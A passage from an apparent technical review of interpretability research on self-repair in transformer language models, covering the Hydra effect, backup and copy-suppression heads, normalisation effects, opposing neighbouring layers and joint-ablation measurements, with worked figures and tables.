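In erasure, the later layer always cancels the first layer's contribution (f = −x), so the output is 0 whether or not the first layer is present. In self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value u, and f is u when the first layer is removed, so the output is u in both cases.

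If u is 3, removing the first layer raises the later layer's contribution by 3 in both arrangements, from −3 to 0 in erasure and from 0 to 3 in repair. Both have a total effect of zero and the same compensatory effect. They differ in the later layer's contribution in the intact run, which is negative in erasure and zero in repair.

A small ablation score means different things in these two cases. Under repair, the first layer did produce the output in the intact model, so ablation understates its role. Under erasure, the first layer's contribution is removed before the output, so the score of zero is accurate and the direct effect of 3 is misleading.

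The Chinchilla model partly showed both effects, and the balance shifted with depth. When earlier layers were removed, attention layers accounted for considerably more of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs predicted the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that lowered the logit less than before. The 92% figure therefore comes from a layer where other attention layers barely took over. Ahmad and colleagues later studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found components that oppose an earlier signal even when nothing has been removed.

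### What the Hydra experiment could not show

The experiment covered one model and one task, the recall of single facts. It also treated each layer as a unit, although an attention layer contains many heads whose responses may differ or cancel out. It could not show which heads compensated, or whether the same heads did so on different prompts.

McGrath and colleagues also measured compensation only by the logit of one token. A later layer can raise the logit of "baseball", for example, without replacing anything else the missing layer supplied, such as information for other layers to use. They note that separating these possibilities would require ablating several layers. They also ablated the layer only at the last position, so later attention heads could still read what it had written at earlier positions.

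In 2024, Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads rather than whole layers, and used general text like that seen in pretraining rather than factual recall prompts. They still found self-repair across several models, but it was incomplete and noisy.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) first studied how layers behave with nothing removed from the model. They measured the cosine of the angle between the vectors that two layers add to the residual stream. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

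Over about 100,000 tokens, the vectors added by neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven families of open models: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Some pairs reached −0.4. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. If two layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

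Models learn this opposition in pretraining. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, had appeared by 21%, and then strengthened. It also depends on the text. Of the 31 neighbouring pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 had a cosine below −0.1 at line breaks, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Each extra 1,000 tokens of context added about one opposing pair. McGrath and colleagues had asked whether sequence length affects the Hydra effect. The context-length result suggests that it may, although Patrawala and colleagues measured something different.

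To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before passing it to the next layer. The next layer's output opposed the contribution, and this opposition grew nearly linearly with the factor. But when the factor was 0, which removed the contribution, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing vector, most strongly in the early layers.

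If the layer only cancelled its predecessor, it would have nothing to cancel at 0, and the cosine would also be about 0. The positive value suggests that the layer supplied some of the missing content itself. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in use, and that this support may come from a mechanism unrelated to the opposition.

They also asked whether a layer opposes everything the previous layer writes. They approximated the layer's response to a small input change Δ as linear, then looked for directions of Δ in which the response is λΔ for some number λ. After the layer, the stream contains (1 + λ)Δ, so a λ of −1 means complete cancellation, 0 means no response, and 0.5 means a 50% increase.

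Among the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's output was largest, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 for opposing pairs and around 0 for other pairs. The next layer therefore cancels some of what it receives and strengthens other parts. Removing a whole layer takes away both the cancelled and the strengthened content, and a single ablation score cannot separate them. The 50 directions accounted for only slightly more than 15% of the variance in the earlier layer's output, so most of that output remains undescribed.

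Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, filters out the wrong ones. They did not test this idea.

### Is dropout the cause?

Chinchilla compensated despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. Dropout may still contribute to compensation in models trained with it, and may account for some of the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

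*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of head 9 in layer 9 increased steadily with further training on the IOI task until an abrupt shift. The paper returns to the dropout explanation, suggesting that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit had produced more backup heads, and calls for further investigation. The increase alone does not show which of the two was responsible. Repeating the same training with dropout switched off would test dropout's role directly.

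Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between neighbouring layers in five of the seven model families they studied, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They tentatively link its absence to dropout, which both designs use. These two families also differ from the other five in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about dropout. It does show that opposition between neighbouring layers and backup heads are separate phenomena, because GPT-2 small has backup heads.

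McGrath and colleagues offered another possibility, which they call natural dropout and present as conjecture. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that can withstand the damage will do better during training, even if nothing breaks afterwards.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause of this redundancy in the training data. A text often contains several clues to the same hidden fact, such as its topic. A model can learn separate routes for inferring this fact from different clues, and when one route is removed, the others still supply the fact.

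To test this, they trained ten pairs of small transformers on artificial sequences of 16 segments. In the training data for one model of each pair, a hidden state influenced every segment, so each segment held evidence about the others. The other model's data had similar surface statistics but no shared state. When they removed single heads, later layers compensated clearly in the models trained on data with a shared state and hardly at all in the others. By the end of training, the difference was 1.82 standard deviations.

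Removing whole layers gave a weaker difference, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rohweder and colleagues think this is because a layer contains several heads whose removal can have opposite effects later in the model. If so, whole-layer experiments like the one on Chinchilla may miss some of the compensation between heads.

They then trained two 17-million-parameter models, one on text generated by a nested grammar and the other on sequences in which each token depended only on the few before it. The grammar model showed the Hydra effect more strongly than OLMo-1B, a model trained on real text. The other model did not develop it.

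These experiments are good evidence that the structure of the data can produce compensation. They don't establish that this structure is the main cause in models trained on ordinary language, because nobody can remove the hierarchy from English while keeping everything else the same.

The mathematical argument is less convincing. It implies that removing one of two routes leaves the right token's score at least as high on average, but the Chinchilla model lost about 30% of the removed contribution. The proof also depends on the assumption that the removed route's contribution averages roughly zero once the hidden state and the other routes are known, which is close to assuming that the route is dispensable.

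### Larger models can make up less of the loss

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that single removals became more informative in larger models on the IOI task, the opposite of what would happen if redundancy simply grew with model size. They studied retrieval heads, which do the same job as name movers. They found self-repair after removing these heads in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order.

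The researchers removed or weakened enough heads in each model to take away a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits, then measured how far the logit difference fell on 2,000 new prompts. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been an unfair comparison because heads contribute different amounts.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost (logits) | Fall in logit difference | Share of the loss made up |
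|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, the logit difference ended up slightly higher than before the removal. Someone using ablation alone would conclude that the retrieval heads are useless in these models and important in the three larger ones, although the heads contributed about the same amount in all six.

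Part of the difference comes from heads that normally suppress the right answer, which have less influence in the larger models. But the larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads in the 12-billion-parameter model at their normal output so that they could not compensate, the logit difference fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. Yet the heads outside the removed and suppressing groups had together restored only 0.07. The researchers suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that cancel one another, but they have not tested this.

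The model also compensates when heads are damaged rather than removed. When Gupta and colleagues deliberately reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410M model to crude 4-bit precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Compensation therefore occurs even without the artificial values that ablation substitutes for a head's output.

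The trend with size is based on only one trained model at each size, and most of the change occurs in a single step, between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The Chinchilla model is about as large as Pythia 6.9B but restored about 70% of its loss in the middle layers, compared with 32% for Pythia. The two experiments differ in the model family, the task and the parts removed, so neither percentage can serve as a general correction for ablation scores.

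## What does the compensating, and whether it was active beforehand

There are three competing explanations of self-repair, and they differ over what the later parts of the network were doing before the removal.

On the recruitment account, the model has spare parts that contribute little until a main part fails. Gong and colleagues describe the IOI backup heads as a dormant branch that becomes active when the name movers are removed.

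On the side-effect account, removing a part puts the network into a state that real text may never produce, and other parts that exist for different reasons happen to raise the right answer's score without taking over the removed part's job. Rushing and Nanda warn that many reported cases of self-repair may be side effects of this kind.

According to the release account, a later part of the model was already opposing the signal before it was removed. Removing the signal leaves less to oppose, so the opposition shrinks and the answer partly recovers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this one mechanism explains what others have interpreted as self-repair.

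Recruitment corresponds to the repair described earlier, and release corresponds to the erasure. A small ablation score is therefore misleading under recruitment and partly correct under release. If the response is a side effect, the score is too low because of how the researcher ran the test.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

To study single heads, Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of The Pile, its training data. They resample-ablated each attention head in turn and measured self-repair in the logit of the actual next token. They also shifted the logits to average zero, because otherwise a rise shared by every token could be mistaken for repair of the correct one.

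Most heads contribute directly on only a few tokens, so the researchers averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and the same was true of other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The repair was partial, so removing a head usually still lowered the logit noticeably.

The results vary widely around the averages, so no simple rule, such as "late heads recover 70%", fits them. Token-by-token plots of single heads in Pythia-410M show that removing the same head can lower the logit by almost nothing on one token and by more than the head's direct effect on another. On some tokens the logit rose, so the model did better without the head. One head in layer 20 had large direct effects that barely predicted the effect of removing it.

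Rushing and Nanda do not think self-repair ruins the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out when self-repair hides a good part of their effect. It is more likely to cause errors about borderline components, especially if it is stronger for some than for others.

Even attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP take the same input, so the last MLP never receives the output of the last heads. Only the final normalisation comes after those heads, so it must be the source of this repair.

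### How normalisation restores a logit

Let r be the stream at the end of the model, u the direction for the right token, and σ the number that the final normalisation divides by. The logit is

logit = u · r / σ

Ablating a last-layer head changes its output by some vector Δh. The stream becomes r + Δh, which has a different size, so the divisor changes to σ′:

new logit = u · (r + Δh) / σ′ = (σ/σ′) · (logit + ΔDE)

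Here ΔDE = u · Δh / σ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head loses a direct effect of 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the lost direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

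A 2% rescaling matters this much because it multiplies the whole logit, of which the head supplied only a small share. Rescaling changes a logit difference less because the difference is usually smaller than the logit itself. For the average IOI difference of 3.56, the same rescaling adds only 0.07.

The divisor tends to shrink because several components often push towards the right token at once. The output of a head that does so probably points roughly the same way as the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. A replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point that way and restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this with one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero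 ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's own output had been increasing it.

Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because the ratio of repair to direct effect is extreme on some tokens, and they counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100% before averaging. They note that the result could also mean that normalisation restores more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. The figure is a share of the direct effect, but their discussion sometimes treats it as a share of the self-repair.

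The problem can be severe when a researcher removes many components at once. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the components that contributed most to a prediction and divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the sum of their contributions. In GPT-2 this ratio was negative because the logits rose. Oskin therefore prefers a form of logit difference, the predicted token's logit minus that of its strongest rival. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the divisor at its normal value during ablation.

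### Parts that oppose the answer in the intact model

Normalisation accounts for only part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda traced another part to individual neurons that suppressed the correct token before the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues had seen whole MLP layers do. These neurons suppress the token less once the ablation removes the signal they respond to, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

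In one experiment on Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the final MLP. On the tokens where this MLP repaired most, they picked out the neuron with the largest share of the repair. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The MLP as a whole usually supported the right token, so measuring only whole layers would have missed the opposition inside it.

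A few neurons can account for much of the response. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed with the text, though, and in Pythia-160M no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An estimated 40% of the neurons in the last layer also change a little, in ways that largely cancel out, so a short list of neurons does not describe the whole response.

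Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is the best-understood opposing component. *Copy Suppression* describes what it does in three steps:

- Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
- The head attends back to the earlier "love".
- It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the right word, "war".

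The evidence for this comes largely from the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96%, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

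On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" in the sentence and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker and the head suppresses it less. This is the simplest case of release. The head does the same thing on ordinary text, where it makes the model less overconfident, so its function isn't to repair damage.

Copy suppressors can also compensate for one another. Once one has suppressed a token, the model no longer predicts that token strongly, so later suppressors suppress it less. If the earlier one is removed, the later ones suppress the token more.

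### Heads that take over

The two opposing heads account for 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task, so other parts account for most of it. The weights studied in *Copy Suppression* indicate that when the name movers copy a name, the opposing heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. The prediction of "Mary" does not seem to be the signal that holds them back, because most of them barely changed when *Copy Suppression* deleted the direction for "Mary" from their input.

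Gong and colleagues give two reasons to think that this response is more than a side effect. First, they ranked heads by how much their importance grew after a removal, and scored each ranking so that 1 means all the published backups came top and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.94 after removing the three name movers, but averaged 0.40 after removing other sets of three heads matched for depth and for the damage their removal did, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Second, the backups stood out more clearly when they froze the normalisation, which should have made a side effect of normalisation disappear.

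Holding the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers sharply reduced the lead for the right name, so those heads compensate for the loss. They were not necessarily inactive beforehand, because a head that normally opposes the right name can compensate by opposing it less, and holding its output fixed would prevent that too.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much each mechanism contributes. They split the outcome of a removal as follows:

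fall in logit difference = contribution removed − release by copy suppressors − response of all other components − effect of normalisation

After losing ten retrieval heads, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. Removing twenty or more heads led the other components to contribute at least twice as much as the copy suppressors. Neither weaker copy suppression nor the other components alone explain the repair in this model. The 0.51 does not measure recruitment alone, because it also includes any MLP that opposed the answer less than before.

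The balance differs between models. When 0.5 logits of retrieval were removed, release made up for about 73% of the loss in Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, but only about 10% in the 12-billion-parameter one. The smaller model had more suppression to release, since its copy suppressors normally reduced the right answer's lead by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model.

Gupta and colleagues also tested what the backups respond to. They hid the retrieval heads' output from selected backup heads while every other component still received it. The backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas it had risen when the retrieval heads were removed entirely. These backups therefore seem to respond to changes that other components pass on rather than directly to the missing output.

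#### Taking over without being a spare part

Rushing and Nanda suggest a reason why several heads might be able to do the same job. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Suppose the stream carries a signal that a name still has to be copied. The first head able to copy it does so and adds a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, only the first signal is present, and a later head responds by copying the name. The later head would be doing its ordinary job, which the earlier head has usually already finished on this input.

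Some of the evidence fits. On general text, the IOI backup heads sometimes copy names with nothing removed. They also start copying when researchers give them the stream that the name movers normally read, although this effectively deletes everything in between. Rushing and Nanda tested other heads by adding a head's own output to its input. One head in GPT-2 Medium reduced its contribution in proportion to the amount added, as if its output marked the job as done. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both effects.

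Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda report, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for heads that attend to the previous token, or for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They add that circuits with several dependent steps, such as the IOI heads that steer the name movers away from "John", would be hard to repeat at every layer. They suggest that some jobs are too basic or too resource-intensive to be done iteratively, so the hypothesis may hold only for some heads.

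### Turning the signal down by degrees

Removing a signal compares only two states, with the signal and without it. This can't show whether a later component switches on at some point as the signal weakens or responds gradually throughout. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues addressed this by varying the signal's strength.

They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, for a verdict of true or false on each statement in the pairs described earlier. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to a chosen dose. If a is its normal value on a statement and a′ its value on the partner, the dose of any replacement value v is

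λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

The dose uses the scale introduced earlier, with the normal value at +1, the partner's value at −1 and the midpoint at 0. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, so zero ablation would reverse the signal at double strength rather than remove it.

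At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later components contributed. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the lead of the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

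The slope γ describes how a component responds to the core, and "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal. A counterweight is a component with a negative slope, and a relay is one with a positive slope. For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.79, so it opposes the right verdict. Without the core's signal it contributes −0.39, so the verdict regains 0.40 even though the neuron still opposes it.

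Of the 81 components the researchers tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A reliable slope doesn't mean that a component also passed the test for a straight line. For that test, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Beyond −1, the response levelled off and the lines no longer applied.

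The slope tends to be steeper when the vector that the core writes more closely matches the weights through which a later component reads the stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The match can't predict whether the slope is positive or negative. It also correlates about as strongly with the component's contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to compensation.

The researchers repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using two name movers as the core and swapping the names between paired sentences. Seven of the ten heads that the core could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Five of them were backup heads identified in earlier work. The copy suppressor in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the steepest backup. The other opposing head had a curved response, which became linear once the researchers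 controlled the copy suppressor as well.

#### Why 4.5% does not contradict 30%

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%. The two figures are shares of different things, because Rushing and Nanda measured changes in the correct token's whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured changes in a single component's contribution. A small rescaling of a large logit can offset much of the effect of removing one head. For example, a 2% rescaling adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but changes a contribution of −0.5 by only 0.01.

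Rescaling also can't explain why one Gemma neuron went from −1.42 to +1.22 on true statements as the dose moved past full reversal, because multiplying by a positive number can't change a sign.

The interventions also differ. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, but replacing a core neuron's value with its opposite may not. In some of the dose experiments the stream grew longer, so normalisation weakened every contribution. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters for deletions and say that their own check does not apply to deletions. Both figures can be right, but a researcher who deletes heads still has to control for normalisation.

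### What a straight line leaves open

The straight lines are evidence against a sharp switch, in which a component stays inactive until the signal falls below some level and then turns on. They are weaker evidence that the relationship is straight rather than gently curved. Ahmad and colleagues report that joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses about four times better than their lines did, and a quadratic curve about six times better.

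A straight line also doesn't rule out a backup in the ordinary sense. In the invented model of a dormant backup described earlier, the backup supplies 1 − q of the output, where q is the strength of the main set. It supplies nothing when the main set is intact, half when the main set is at half strength, and everything when the main set is gone. Plotted against q, the backup's contribution is a straight line with a negative slope. Judged by the slope alone, this backup would count as a counterweight, although it never opposes anything.

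A component's contribution at a dose of +1, which is the intact model, indicates what it was doing beforehand. Some of the 52 counterweights clearly oppose the verdict at that dose, such as the neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, but others do not. For a neuron in layer 24 of the same model, the fitted line is 0.095 − 0.093λ, where λ is the dose. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model, 0.095 when the core's signal is removed, and 0.188 when the signal is reversed. This neuron could be described as a dormant backup that gradually takes over, or as having evidence of its own, worth 0.095, that the core's influence cancels until the core weakens. The measurements fit both descriptions equally well.

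The swap may also fail to trigger some backups. A dose changes only what differs between two prompts. At a dose of 0, a name mover writes the average of its outputs for the two names, and that average may still signal to later heads that a name has been copied. A backup that responds only when this signal is missing would stay inactive at every dose from +1 to −1. Two of the published backup heads showed no measurable response to the swap, although Wang and colleagues had identified them as backups by removing all three name movers. Their effects may have been too small to detect, and the third name mover could still respond throughout. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that is uncoupled in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

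The evidence is also narrow. The main experiment measured one answer position in one true-or-false task. The researchers chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" or "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the network as a whole. The IOI test avoids this selection but covers only ten heads, and its results depend partly on the measurement from the intact model. Without that measurement, two of the heads no longer qualify, and one head that the core cannot reach now qualifies.

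The dose experiments therefore show that much of the response is gradual and that some of it is the release of existing opposition, but not that all self-repair is release. For the IOI backups, release and recruitment may be the same mechanism, in which the name movers suppress the backups and the backups copy the name when that suppression weakens.

### How much opposition there is to release

If release is common, the intact model must contain a lot of opposition to the token it predicts. Oskin measured this opposition in 18 models by adding up what every neuron and attention channel contributed to the predicted token's logit. The contributions against the token typically totalled seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, a net contribution of 10 would consist of 80 in favour and 70 against.

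In a GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors lowered the logit by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair but did not separate release from recruitment.

Most of this opposition does not seem to target the token it lowers. Oskin took pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words, and searched for components that suppressed the losing word. The opposition to the losing word was no different from the opposition to any other word. The model predicted the winning word because the components promoting it fired more strongly. Copy suppression, which does target a particular token, may therefore be a special case.

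Oskin also found that about three-quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of its input. Such a layer would respond to any missing signal in proportion to the signal's size. Gradual, linear compensation could then arise without any part dedicated to opposing or backing up others. This would bring the release account close to the side-effect account, though that connection is still a conjecture.

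### Where the opposition comes from in training

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for copy suppression in the Pythia models, based on each model's lead for the right name, measured after every layer. In the four smaller models, the lead rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. They suggest that smaller models overshoot the answer and learn suppression to correct this, and that larger models need less correction, so they have less suppression to release when a head is removed.

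To check this, they examined four of the models at several stages of training. The strength of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. Both rose together in some periods, levelled off or fell in others, and stayed weak in some cases. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed training without intervening in it. The measured overshoot also depends on how they read the intermediate layers.

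The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues studied also responded in the pretrained version of each model, in the same direction as in the instruction-tuned version. In Qwen, they restored 22 to 27% of the lost verdict in the pretrained version and 9 to 10% in the tuned one. Pretraining is therefore enough to produce this compensation. Testing why it does so would require training a model in which the overshoot never develops and checking whether suppression still appears.

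## What happens when several parts are removed together

Researchers have compared removing several parts together with removing each one separately, for attention heads, MLPs, layers and learned features. In some cases, removing them together does far more damage than the sum of the separate effects, as expected if the parts can substitute for one another. In other cases, the damage is about equal to that sum or smaller.

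### Name movers and their backups

On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues removed heads from GPT-2 small one at a time and in groups. The intact model's lead for the right name was 2.57 logits, and the removals lowered it by these amounts:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

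Within each group, removing the parts together has a slightly smaller effect than the sum of removing them separately. The excess comes only from the interaction between the groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 if we treat each group as a single part. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 while the name movers are present and 1.02 once they are gone. Gong and colleagues describe the effects of removing a random set of the same size as approximately additive, but give no figures.

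The backups also compensate for one another, but only after the name movers are removed, so testing the backups alone in an otherwise intact model would not reveal this. With the name movers removed, removing a single backup lowers performance by 0.102 on average. Eight such drops add up to 0.82, but removing all eight backups together lowers performance by 1.02.

Each backup head gradually becomes more important as name movers are removed. Removing a backup head reduces performance by 0.046 on average in the intact model, and by 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after one, two and three name movers are removed. For random heads, the reduction stays between 0.009 and 0.017.

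The lead drops by only 0.28, but the heads' direct effects change much more. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52 to the lead, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Removing the name movers raises the backups' contribution to 1.68 and the other heads' to 0.39. The other heads, which include the two that normally lower the right name's score, change by 1.17, slightly more than the backups' 1.11.

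This may be why removing all eleven heads doesn't end the behaviour. A lead of about 1.27 remains, and the model's accuracy on the task is still 71%. If other heads are still compensating, even the figure of 1.30 from removing all eleven together understates what they do.

Removing the backups takes away their ordinary contribution as well as their response to the removal of the name movers, so the 1.02 includes both. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, which blocked only the response, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

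### Most of the backups barely respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. For each backup, they compared the effect of removing it from the intact model with the effect of removing it after the three name movers had already been removed. The difference between the two effects is the backup's interaction with the name movers as a group.

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect alone | Effect without name movers | Interaction |
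|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| Layer 10, head 1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| Layer 10, head 6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| Layer 9, head 7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
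| Layer 11, head 9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| Layer 11, head 2 | Favours the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers hardly interact with them. Removing these three matters about as much whether or not the name movers are present, so they seem to make small contributions alongside the name movers rather than substitute for them. Two other heads supply 0.86 of the total interaction of 1.06. Head 2 in layer 11 has the larger share, 0.596, and normally pushes the model away from the right answer. About 0.36 of its share comes from no longer pushing against the right name, and the rest comes from supporting it.

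That head also shows why it matters how many parts a researcher removes first. Its interaction with the strongest name mover alone, head 9 in layer 9, is 0.008, too small to distinguish from zero. Its dependence on the name movers becomes visible only when more of them are missing, as in the three-way either-or model. In contrast, head 10 in layer 10 has an interaction of +0.050 with the strongest name mover alone and −0.015 with all three.

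Interaction also explains the gap between the two scores given earlier for head 9 in layer 9, 2.575 under denoising and 0.294 under noising. Head 6 in the same layer scores 1.085 under denoising and −0.473 under noising, so removing it from the intact model improves the answer. Adding up the three name movers' separate effects doesn't give a sensible estimate of what they do together under either method. Their denoising effects add up to 4.48, more than the 3.68 lost by ablating every head in the model, and their noising effects add up to only 0.20.

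### Do the two IOI studies disagree?

In both studies, the single effects of the eight backup heads add up to more when the name movers are removed. The sum rises from 0.45 to 1.51 in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, and from 0.37 to 0.82 in those by Gong and colleagues. The two teams disagree about whether the eight heads form one dormant branch, as Gong and colleagues describe them, or a mixed group in which two heads account for most of the increase.

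Differences in method could explain some of this. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a matching prompt with three different names. As in the dose experiments, such a swap may fail to trigger a backup that responds only when no name has been copied. Neither study tested this explanation.

Gong and colleagues checked that their ranking of backups holds when they replace a head's output with something other than zeros. The ranking scored 0.94 with zeros and 0.96 with outputs drawn from other prompts. But they drew those outputs from random positions in random prompts, so many came from places where the head would not have been copying a name. Their joint and summed effects were measured with zero ablation.

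The choice of token positions to ablate is less likely to explain the difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced outputs at every position. Gong and colleagues state that they read the logits at the last position, but they don't state at which positions they zeroed the heads. The name movers and backups write the answer at the last position, so ablating them elsewhere should have little effect.

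The two studies also measured different things. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their effect on the whole output distribution grew, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured one name's lead over the other. By Gong and colleagues' measure, less than 1% of each backup's effect lay along the difference between the two names. A head that started to promote both names equally could therefore rank high without changing the lead. Even in Gong and colleagues' ranking, only four of the eight published backups were in the top eight.

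Repeating the head-by-head measurements on the same prompts with zero ablation would show how much of the disagreement comes from the replacement values. Until then, the total of 1.30 is good evidence that some of the eleven heads substitute for one another, but not that all eight backups do.

### Redundancy between neighbouring MLPs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found redundancy between whole MLPs in GPT-2 small, on a task about years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer endings above 32. The score is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the other endings.

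Removing the MLP in layer 1, counting from zero, lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. These drops add up to 0.891, but removing both MLPs together lowered it by 1.107. The difference, 0.216, is their interaction, and it was still 0.194 when the researchers used matched prompts instead of averages as replacements. The MLPs in layers 2 and 3 also had a positive interaction, of 0.134.

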